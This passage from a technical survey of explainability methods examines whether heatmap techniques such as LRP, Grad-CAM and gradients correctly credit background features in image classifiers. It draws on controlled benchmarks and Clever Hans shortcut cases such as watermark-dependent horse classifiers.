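A heatmap for "castle" should differ from a heatmap of the same picture for an unrelated class. Gu and colleagues checked this for LRP with three pretrained networks, including VGG16. For each picture, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth map for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The maps were almost identical. In photographs of zebras and elephants together, the map for either animal highlighted both. If the same happened with the castle photograph, red on the lamppost would not mark it as evidence for "castle" in particular.

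Gu and colleagues used the z⁺ rule in all layers but the first. It passes relevance back only along positive contributions:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{x_i^{(l)} w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}^{(l)} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j^{(l+1)}, \qquad w_{ij}^+ = \max(0, w_{ij})$$

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, explain why this rule loses track of the class. Each layer multiplies the relevances by a matrix without negative entries. Take a layer with two units and the matrix

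$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that one class starts with relevances (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After one layer they have (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). After two layers they have (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). Every layer shrinks the difference to 30% of what it was, so after five layers it is about 0.002. Real layers have different matrices, but Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting point into the same map, apart from an overall factor.

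Basic LRP escapes this because it also passes on negative contributions. With the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.4 \\ -0.5 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

the difference between the two classes grows by a factor of 1.9 per layer. Sixt and colleagues tested a range of backpropagation rules on VGG16 and ResNet-50 by starting from random relevances and measuring how similar the results became. Apart from basic LRP and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference picture, all of them converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same map up to scale.

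This matters for the castle because its heatmap came from LRP-CMP, which uses basic LRP in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional ones. When Sixt and colleagues tested two versions of this mixture, changing the last layers of VGG16 mostly made whole regions of the maps stronger or weaker and left the fine detail within them much the same. The castle class could therefore have determined how much relevance the area around the lamppost received, while the convolutional layers placed it on the lamppost's outline for reasons unrelated to castles. The map alone cannot show whether this happened.

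Gu and colleagues explain the similar maps differently. They point out that the same ReLU units are active, and max pooling selects the same units, whichever class is being explained. They think this also makes plain gradients insensitive to the class. But Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found that plain gradients on VGG16 change greatly with the class, although they depend on the same active units. Sixt and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the evidence better.

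Nie and colleagues studied guided backpropagation, a method that computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. They proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and many filters, the resulting map is approximately the input image itself, whichever class is being explained. Filters that respond to a patch tend to resemble it, and guided backpropagation adds up the active filters using only positive weights, so their sum looks like the patch. Plain gradients use both positive and negative weights, which produces noise in an untrained network. A lamppost can show up clearly in a guided-backpropagation map just because it is in the photograph.

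Gu and colleagues proposed a correction called contrastive LRP. It computes a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, for the opposite of the class and subtracts it:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The opposite of "castle" can be either all the other classes together, with the castle score spread evenly over them, or the castle class with the signs of its last-layer weights reversed. Most of the lamppost's credit cancels if it supports every class equally, but some remains if it supports "castle" more than the others. In photographs with several animals, the new maps highlighted the right one. Sixt and colleagues object that subtracting two nearly identical maps does not remove the convergence, so the result depends on the small difference between them.

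On a removal test the gain was modest. Gu and colleagues covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the most relevant point of each map and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell:

| Map used to choose the patch | Average fall, AlexNet | Average fall, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| LRP | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.20 | 0.39 |
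| Guided backpropagation | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Guided backpropagation did best on VGG16, even though its maps barely depend on the class. Sixt and colleagues note that ImageNet pictures usually contain only one kind of object. A map that highlights the most conspicuous object will then do well on a removal test, even if it would highlight the same object for any class.

The same limitation applies to part of the LRP developers' defence of their method. Critics replaced the last layers of a network with random weights and found that LRP maps hardly changed, which suggests that the maps do not depend on those layers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) reply that this test favours noisy methods. They proved that the usual measure of similarity between two maps is lowest, on average, when the maps are statistically unrelated, so a method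 that outputs pure noise would pass easily. Gradient maps resemble noise, which may be why they do well on the test.

They also argue that a good explanation should survive some of the randomisation. If the output of the lower layers does not depend on a patch of grass, no choice of upper layers can make the network's output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is at least three times as active as another of the same size. By their theorem, when the stronger group's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more under random weights is at most about 10%.

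Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method rated most relevant in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The regions chosen by LRP and guided backpropagation affected the output more than those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test, and the blurring results show that LRP maps contain real information about what the network uses. But Binder and colleagues do not refute the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, which compares two classes in one trained network and involves no random weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. It argues that these maps show which information in the picture the network uses for its decision, not how much each input contributes. On that view, a lamppost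 marked red would show that the network uses the lamppost, but not how much it counts towards "castle".

### Credit for places where the object might have been

Plain gradients are sensitive to the class, but they can highlight places where the decisive object appears in other images, even if something irrelevant occupies those places in the image being explained. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this feature leakage.

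Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The networks labelled 99.99% of test pictures correctly, and blanking the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the researchers trained new networks on pictures with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. This supports their explanation, because the pattern was the same in both datasets.

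A simple classifier shows why this happens. Suppose the evidence for a castle can appear in any of five places, and the network adds up all five:

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

In a picture with the evidence in the first place, $x_1 = 1$ and the others are zero. The gradient is nevertheless 1 for all five, because new evidence in any of them would raise the score. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. Their pictures have $d$ blocks. The signal is in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random, and everything else is faint noise. For this data there is a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes whose gradient satisfies

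$$\lVert \nabla_j \rVert = c > 0 \ \text{ for } j \le d/2, \qquad \lVert \nabla_j \rVert = 0 \ \text{ for } j > d/2$$

where $\nabla_j$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to block $j$. The gradient thus ignores blocks that never contain the signal but cannot show which of the others contains it now. The theorem only says that such a classifier exists. In an experiment with ten blocks and 10,000 hidden units, though, training produced the same pattern.

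As in the investment example, the gradient correctly shows where a change would affect the score, not what produced the score. Multiplying the gradient by the input solves this problem in the five-place example because the empty places have the value zero. It may not solve it in BlockMNIST, where the irrelevant block contains bright lines, or in a photograph with a lamppost where castles often appear.

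Adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to mislead the network, largely removed the leakage in these experiments, because the network learns not to react to faint evidence in the wrong place. The castle network was an ordinary pretrained VGG16, without adversarial training.

Shah and colleagues also tested gradients on ordinary photographs. They trained one new network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the pixels with the smallest, then compared the two. For standard ResNets on two photograph datasets, the network trained on the largest-gradient pixels did worse whenever the networks saw under 40% of each picture. This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, so it is only indirect evidence about what the original network used.

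### Credit for cancelling noise

A suppressor variable gets credit for a different reason: the model does use it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* gives a minimal example. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1. One feature measures the label with some noise $\eta$, and the other measures only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second feature is useless by itself, since the noise is unrelated to the label. But subtracting it from the first gives a perfect classifier:

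$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z$$

Suppose $z = 1$ and $\eta = -0.5$. Then $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, and gradient times input gives each feature a relevance of 0.5. If $\eta = 0.5$ instead, the relevances are 1.5 and −0.5. The suppressor's relevance changes sign with the noise, although the label and the output are the same in both cases.

The paper then lets the two features share only part of their noise. If the noise has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear classifier has the weights

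$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, which are among the values in the paper, the weights are 0.703 and −0.711. The feature unrelated to the label has a slightly larger weight in absolute value than the one that carries all the information, so keeping only the highest-ranked features would not remove the unrelated one.

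Gradients, LRP, integrated gradients and the usual form of Shapley values all credit the suppressor, $x_2$. Pixel-flipping, the test Bykov and colleagues used to check their heatmaps, also credits it, because the classifier gets worse without it. A few methods give it zero credit. One of them, Pattern, measures each feature's covariance with the model's output. In the minimal example the output equals $z$, which has zero covariance with $x_2$. Computing the covariance requires data as well as the model.

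Whether removing a suppressor changes the output depends on how it is removed. Setting $x_2$ to zero while leaving $x_1$ alone changes the output from 1 to 0.5 in the first example. Removing the noise itself would change both features but leave the output at 1. Editing a lamppost out of a photograph may be closer to the second case, because the edit also restores the wall behind it. If a network used the lamppost only to correct for the hidden wall, the castle score might barely move, and the lamppost's relevance would look like an artefact.

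### Should a heatmap describe the model or the world?

Haufe and colleagues regard credit for a suppressor as a failure of the explanation. They turn the data-based sense of "important" into a condition for methods, the statistical association property, where $e_j$ is the importance that a method gives to feature $X_j$:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

Haufe and colleagues begin their argument with what people want to use explanations for. A doctor may reject a sound model because its explanation highlights something unrelated to the disease. A scientist may mistake a suppressor for a discovery. A company that finds its hiring model uses an applicant's sex cannot tell from the relevance whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove an irrelevant difference from another feature. They conclude that explaining the model's function alone is not enough for any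 of these purposes.

Draelos and Carin take the opposite view. They write that if a model recognises trains by their tracks or boats by the water, the explanation should highlight the tracks or the water. They would judge a heatmap only by whether it highlights the locations the model used. Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the model" describes the same aim.

In the suppressor example, an engineer who relied on a heatmap with no credit for $x_2$ would also have no warning of one way the classifier can fail. If the sensor for $x_2$ breaks and always reads zero, the classifier's output becomes $z + \eta$, and large noise will produce wrong labels. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to know every feature a model uses, and write that most existing methods aim to provide this. They object that the resulting maps do not show why the model uses a feature, and that people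 draw conclusions as if they did.

Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods generally fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. This diagnosis fits this dispute well but Grad-CAM less well, because Grad-CAM is designed to explain a network's decision and can still credit cells that the network never uses in making it.

The castle question is about VGG16 itself, so heatmaps there should be judged against the model. Haufe's group applies the stricter standard in its own tests, such as those on the synthetic images of XAI-TRIS, so some of the credit labelled "false" in those tests may go to features that the classifier uses.

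## Controlled experiments with backgrounds known to be irrelevant

The formulas show that heatmaps can credit features a network doesn't use, but not how often this happens in trained networks or how large the error is. To measure that, researchers need to know in advance how much credit each feature in a picture should get. They rarely know this for ordinary photographs, because a network may have learned to use an object's surroundings. Researchers therefore plant features themselves, so that the design of the experiment determines the correct credit.

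Some experimental designs establish more firmly than others that a network ignores a background feature. If researchers cut every connection between part of the image and the output, the network can't depend on that part. If they only make an object equally common in all classes, the network has no reason to use it, but they still have to check that it doesn't. Several benchmarks skip this check and treat any credit a heatmap gives to a feature as false if the feature is unrelated to the label.

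### A strip that cannot affect the output

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG16 so that the bottom of the picture cannot affect its output. The network's last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and they permanently set to zero all the weights through which the next layer would read the bottom nine rows. The top five rows still draw on pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 of the picture's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, have no effect on the output. They then trained the network on ImageNet. The correct class was among its five most probable for 87.0% of the validation pictures, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this change.

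For the test, they made 100 pictures by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another from the same class, with the seam at the edge of the unseen strip. An image generator produced another 100 pictures, each with two animals of the same kind stacked on top of each other. Any credit for the unseen strip is an error. They measured it as

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

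where $\Lambda$ is the heatmap and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of its squared values. All the methods they tested belong to the Grad-CAM family:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
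| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The measure squares the heatmap values, so these percentages are not shares of the total relevance, and a completely even heatmap would score $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 49%. Grad-CAM's 22.7% therefore means that its heatmap was a little under half as intense in the strip as over the whole picture, while EigenCAM highlighted the strip about as strongly as everything else.

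AblationCAM does hardly better than Grad-CAM even though it doesn't use gradients, so gradients are not the cause of the error. It switches off one feature map at a time and weights each map by how far the score falls. Like Grad-CAM, it gives a feature map the same weight at every position, which is the source of the problem according to the Grad-CAM theorem.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues did not test LRP, and this design would reveal little about it, because LRP assigns no relevance to a cell whose connecting weights are all zero. Integrated gradients likewise assigns none to pixels that can't affect the output. Any false positives from these methods would be on pixels connected to the output, as the lamppost's pixels are in an ordinary VGG16.

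### Objects that are equally common in every class

Yang and Kim controlled the training data rather than altering the network. To build their benchmark, Benchmarking Attribution Methods (BAM), they cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. They made 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

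Each kind of object appears equally often in all ten scenes, so the objects give no information about the scene. Removing them raised the scene classifier's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5% and lowered the object classifier's to 9.7%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. The removal also made the scene classifier more confident for most pictures.

The scene classifier's scores may still have depended on the objects. Removing a dog also uncovers the piece of bedroom behind it, and either change could have raised the confidence. Yang and Kim therefore claim only that the dog affects the scene classifier's output less than the piece of scene it covers would, so it should get less credit. Grad-CAM and plain gradients met this requirement more often than the other methods.

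They also varied how informative a planted dog was. In one training set, it appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and nowhere else. In others, it appeared in between two and all ten scene classes. When only bamboo forests had the dog, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten classes had it, the accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's credit for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's importance, while the other heatmaps changed much less. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's outline throughout, as expected from the proof that its maps resemble the picture itself.

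Yang and Kim placed a dog in a scene and adjusted its pixels until the scores for all classes were almost the same as without it, though it still looked like a dog. In one example, the vector of class scores had a length of 31.9 and moved by only 0.2. Because the scores barely changed, they expected the credit for that region to stay within 10% of its value without the dog. With most methods, including integrated gradients and gradient times input, it rose well above that range in over 80% of the pictures. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were again the exceptions.

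Some of this credit may be for real contributions that cancel out. If the dog's ears raised the bedroom score and its legs lowered it by the same amount, the output would not change. Yang and Kim used only positive relevance for these maps, so the maps would show the ears but not the legs. A reader would still wrongly conclude that the dog had made "bedroom" more likely.

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. This is exactly right for ResNet-50, which counts every position in a map equally, so Grad-CAM does well here. It does badly in the masked VGG16 because the next layer weights each position separately and gives many of them zero.

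The planted content also differs. A dog mainly activates feature maps that have little weight for "bedroom", so Grad-CAM gives those maps little credit wherever they are active. The animal in the unseen strip belongs to the class being explained, so it activates the same feature maps as the visible animal and gets credit through their weights. The castle photograph is closer to the second situation if the lamppost activates the same edge detectors as the towers, and the network there was a VGG16. Grad-CAM's good results in BAM are therefore no reason to trust its maps of that photograph.

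### Networks that ignore a tag

Planted features can also be small marks like those on real medical images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. In some training sets, the tag was paired with a single class, such as hands of children before puberty. Networks trained on these sets learned to rely on the tag.

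To check this, Adebayo and colleagues took pictures that a network had not assigned to the tag's class, added the tag and counted how many switched to that class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every class and all three planted signals (the tag, a stripe and a blurred background). This is a removal test in reverse, but it only detects changes of class, so it could miss a tag that contributes to the score without changing the class.

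They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, to compare each network's heatmap of a tagged picture with an artificial map that highlights only the tag. The similarity should be low for a normal network, because its heatmap should not credit the tag.

| Method | Hands: spurious / normal | Knees: spurious / normal | Dogs: spurious / normal |
|---|---|---|---|
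| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. For normal networks, the similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Adebayo and colleagues treat values between 0.5 and 0.7 as moderate similarity and those above 0.75 as high. They conclude that these methods can wrongly suggest that a network relies on a tag. With the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks resembled the tag-only map more than the gradient maps of networks that relied on the tag did.

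SSIM is a poor way to measure this, though. For two small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same place in two maps, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. If both windows are almost black, the constants dominate and the result is close to 1, whatever faint patterns the windows contain. A map that highlights only a tag is mostly black, so it will resemble any other map that is mostly black. Adebayo and colleagues point out that two random images typically score below 0.1, but this comparison does not apply to maps that are mostly empty. A better baseline would be the similarity between the tag-only map and the same network's map of the picture without the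 tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem using invented heatmaps for simple shapes, some of which had a planted stripe. In an ideal set, the spurious network's map highlighted only the stripe and the normal network's only the shape. These two maps should be very different, but their similarity was 0.990. When pure noise replaced all the heatmaps, it was 0.996. This similarity score, which compares the maps of two networks, is another of Adebayo and colleagues' false-alarm measures. It depends on the same index, so the gaps between spurious and normal networks in the table are more informative than the values themselves.

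Cardozo and colleagues instead tested whether a separate classifier could tell from a single heatmap if a spurious or a normal network had produced it. For each planted feature, they trained 100 networks of each kind and computed integrated-gradients heatmaps for them. The classifier trained on heatmaps from 70 networks of each kind and was tested on heatmaps from the remaining 30. It was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes, 99% to 100% for rendered three-dimensional shapes, and 51%, close to chance, for the invented noise maps.

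The classifier even succeeded on pictures that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to it. For the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that a person could use. They conclude that heatmaps contain much more information about spurious features than Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest.

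That is only a partial reply, because a normal network's heatmap could highlight the stripe in every picture and the classifier could still recognise the network by some other difference. The classifier also needed 140 networks of known type, all trained for the same task, so someone with one VGG16 and one picture of a castle can't make that comparison.

### Backgrounds that are unrelated to the label

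Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, used a larger set of methods, 16 in all, including LRP. Their pictures contain T-shaped and L-shaped blocks like the pieces in Tetris, called tetrominoes, on a background that has no relation to the label. In most of the tasks, a picture $x$ is a weighted sum of the shape $a$ and the background $\eta$:

$$x = \alpha\, a + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

The background is white noise, in which every pixel is independent; smoothed noise, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values; or a greyscale ImageNet photograph. In the simplest task, the network must tell a T in one corner from an L in another. In the hardest, the shapes can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. One measure is the share of a heatmap's total credit that falls on the shape, which is 1 if the map highlights nothing else.

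In most cases, the heatmaps credited the background more when the noise was smooth than when it was white. No method was clearly the best. With smoothed backgrounds and moving shapes, nearly all of them did worse than a Laplace filter, which highlights edges using a fixed formula and ignores the network. Networks with different designs but similar accuracy also produced very different maps.

These experiments count a pixel as relevant only if it is related to the label. When the background is smoothed, a network can also depend on pixels that don't meet this standard. A pixel just outside the shape has nearly the same noise as the pixel just inside it, so the network can subtract one from the other to make the shape clearer. The outside pixel is then a suppressor variable.

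The accuracy figures suggest that the networks exploited this. In the simplest task, the convolutional network classified 90.1% of the pictures correctly on white noise with $\alpha = 0.03$. On smoothed noise it reached 99.9% with a fainter shape, at $\alpha = 0.02$. A network that processed each pixel independently of its neighbours would gain nothing from smoother noise. Much of the "false" credit may therefore be for pixels that the network uses, and replacing those pixels would show how much. The results do not show how often LRP or the other methods credit pixels that have no effect.

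A newer method reduces credit for suppressors, and its main example shows what this can cost. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, introduce PatternLocal. It first approximates the network near the given picture with a linear function. It then credits each feature according to how it varies with that function's output in similar training pictures. On the tetrominoes, PatternLocal put less credit on the background than the other methods they tested. They illustrate it with three features made from two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a disturbance $d$:

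$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

The label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the best classifier takes the sign of

$$f = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$$

The gradient for $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is usually not zero, while PatternLocal gives $x_3$ no credit. Yet the classifier depends on $x_3$. For example, if $s_1 = 2$, $s_2 = 1$ and $d = 3$, the features are 5, −2 and 3, and $f = 2 \times 1 = 2$. Setting $x_3$ to zero changes $f$ to $5 \times (-2) = -10$, which flips the decision. A PatternLocal heatmap could likewise leave out a lamppost that the network depends on.

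In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, using the same mix of backgrounds for all six classes. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds that were not in the training data. They argue that crediting the background in these images is therefore "definitely an error".

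High accuracy shows that the backgrounds rarely caused errors, but the networks may still have used them. A network can only find the edge of a shape by comparing the shape with what lies next to it, and an empty circle differs from a filled one in the background visible inside it. Like the blank centre of the handwritten zero, those pixels can be good evidence without being part of the drawn line.

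Domeniconi and colleagues mainly used these pictures to check which common measures of heatmap quality agreed with the known answers. Average Drop, which keeps the highlighted pixels and records how much confidence the network loses, agreed least. It gives its best possible score to a map that highlights the entire picture. ROAD, which removes pixels in order of relevance and blends the gaps into their surroundings, was much more reliable. This also supports using natural-looking replacements when removing a lamppost.

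### Watermarks and LRP

LRP was not tested in BAM, the masked-network experiment, the tag experiments or the experiment with *Where's Waldo?* pictures. XAI-TRIS includes it but doesn't establish what the networks depend on. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tests LRP most directly. It revisits the case of a horse and car classifier in which a watermark correlated with a label, and tests whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even without that correlation.

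They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent white logo. In one training set the logo appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, in another on half of each, and in the last on none. They trained 25 networks on each kind of data and tested all of them on all three kinds. The numbers below give the chance, in per cent, that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat:

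| Logo in the training pictures | Tested with logo mostly on dogs | Tested with logo on half of each | Tested without logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| On half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| On none | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The results of the networks in the first row fell sharply when the logo no longer went with dogs, which shows that they relied on it. The networks in the second row did about equally well in all three tests. A heatmap method that reflects what a network has learned should therefore give the logo much more credit for the first group than for the second.

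Clark and colleagues divided the average relevance of the logo's pixels by the average over the whole picture, ignoring the sign. In all three groups, this ratio was about 2 when the logo was present and about 1 for the same area when it was absent. The presence of the logo explained 67% of the variation in the ratio for LRP-ε and 54% for LRP-αβ, a variant that weights positive and negative contributions differently. Whether the networks had trained with the logo mostly on dogs or on half of each class explained only 3% for either variant. This difference was in the expected direction, but it was far too small to tell from one heatmap whether a network relied on the logo.

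LRP-ε's results also depended on how brightness was encoded. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale reversed, so that white was 0 and black was 1. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before, but LRP-ε now gave the logo's area less credit when the logo was present than when it was absent, including in the networks that relied on the logo. With a tiny ε, LRP-ε is nearly equivalent to gradient times input, so a bright pixel, whose value was now near 0, got almost no credit, however strongly the score responded to it. LRP-αβ still gave the logo extra credit on the reversed scale, which suggests that LRP-αβ responds more to edges than to brightness.

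Some of the credit for the logo is justified. The networks trained without the logo gave it the most credit, and they also did worst when it appeared mostly on dogs. This suggests that the logo shifted their scores towards "cat". If so, they did depend on it, even though they could not have learned anything about it. The networks trained with the logo on half the images in each class are a better test of false credit. Their results hardly changed when the logo was present, yet it still got about twice the average relevance. Even these networks, however, might use the logo's pixels to work out what lies underneath.

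Clark and colleagues had every test picture both with and without the logo, so the change in each picture's score would have shown how much credit the logo deserved. They report overall accuracy instead. Their networks had only three convolutional layers, and they did not test the mixture of LRP rules used for the castle heatmap. That mixture favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers, as LRP-αβ does. If it is similarly sensitive to edges, a lamppost that contrasts sharply with the wall behind it would receive relevance whether or not VGG16 had learned to associate lampposts with castles.

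## Observations of trained classifiers: when context objects do change the prediction

Heatmaps sometimes credit incidental objects correctly. Researchers have found that some classifiers trained on standard picture collections depend on watermarks, water, bird feeders or people in the background, even though nobody planted these features. In the clearest cases, they confirmed the dependence by editing pictures and running the classifier again.

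### A horse classifier that depended on a watermark

The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older way of statistically summarising small patches of a picture. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

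In their LRP heatmaps, though, the network's relevance was mostly on the horse and rider, while the other classifier's was mostly on a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had one. People had used these pictures as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the watermarks.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the watermark from the corner of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse. The relevance in that corner disappeared, but the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the prediction changed to "horse". They compared this with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

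These two edits are stronger evidence than the heatmap, because LRP can highlight a logo even when a network has not learned to rely on it, as Clark and colleagues found.

The Fisher vector classifier depended on the setting for other classes as well. It recognised boats mainly by the water. Given a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", and its heatmap showed strong evidence against "boat". In some pictures, boats below the horizon received negative relevance because they hid part of the water.

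Removing the watermark barely changed the deep network's output, but the network did rely on artificial borders in aeroplane pictures. It accepted only square pictures, so software padded the others by repeating their edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually added a strip of plain blue, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

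Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they looked at heatmaps one at a time. They found it with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups heatmaps from many pictures by similar patterns. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports that, in tests, SpRAy struggled with complex features and with data in which very few pictures broke the spurious pattern.

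### Models trained without labels

Many newer systems learn in two stages. A large model first learns to represent each picture as a list of numbers, using pictures without class labels, and a small classifier then learns a particular task from these numbers. If the representation depends on a watermark, every classifier built on it can depend on the watermark too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such cases with BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two pictures as similar. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

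One of the models, PubMedCLIP, was trained on medical images. BiLRP attributed the similarity between X-rays of COVID-19 patients to text printed on the images. A classifier built on this model reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. But in one of the two data sources, it wrongly classified 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays as positive.

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested general-purpose models. CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every picture in a truck test lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded to people in photographs of fish. When all the fish pictures contained people and the classes were rebalanced, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins' from 83.1% to 75.6%.

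The logo result is stronger because the test pictures were otherwise the same. The fish comparison used a different selection of pictures, and fish held by people may be harder to identify for other reasons. A model with ordinary supervised training was generally more stable in these tests.

Another example from Kauffmann and colleagues shows that the credit a heatmap gives to background can look like noise and still be accurate. They explained a simple detector of manufacturing defects that measures how far a picture is from its nearest neighbours among defect-free ones. The heatmaps highlighted the defects but also gave some credit to irrelevant background. This credit came mostly from very fine pixel detail, which the detector depended on. When they switched to a better resizing method that smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The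 Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported flawed strategies in every detector it covered, at least for some pictures.

### Backgrounds in ImageNet

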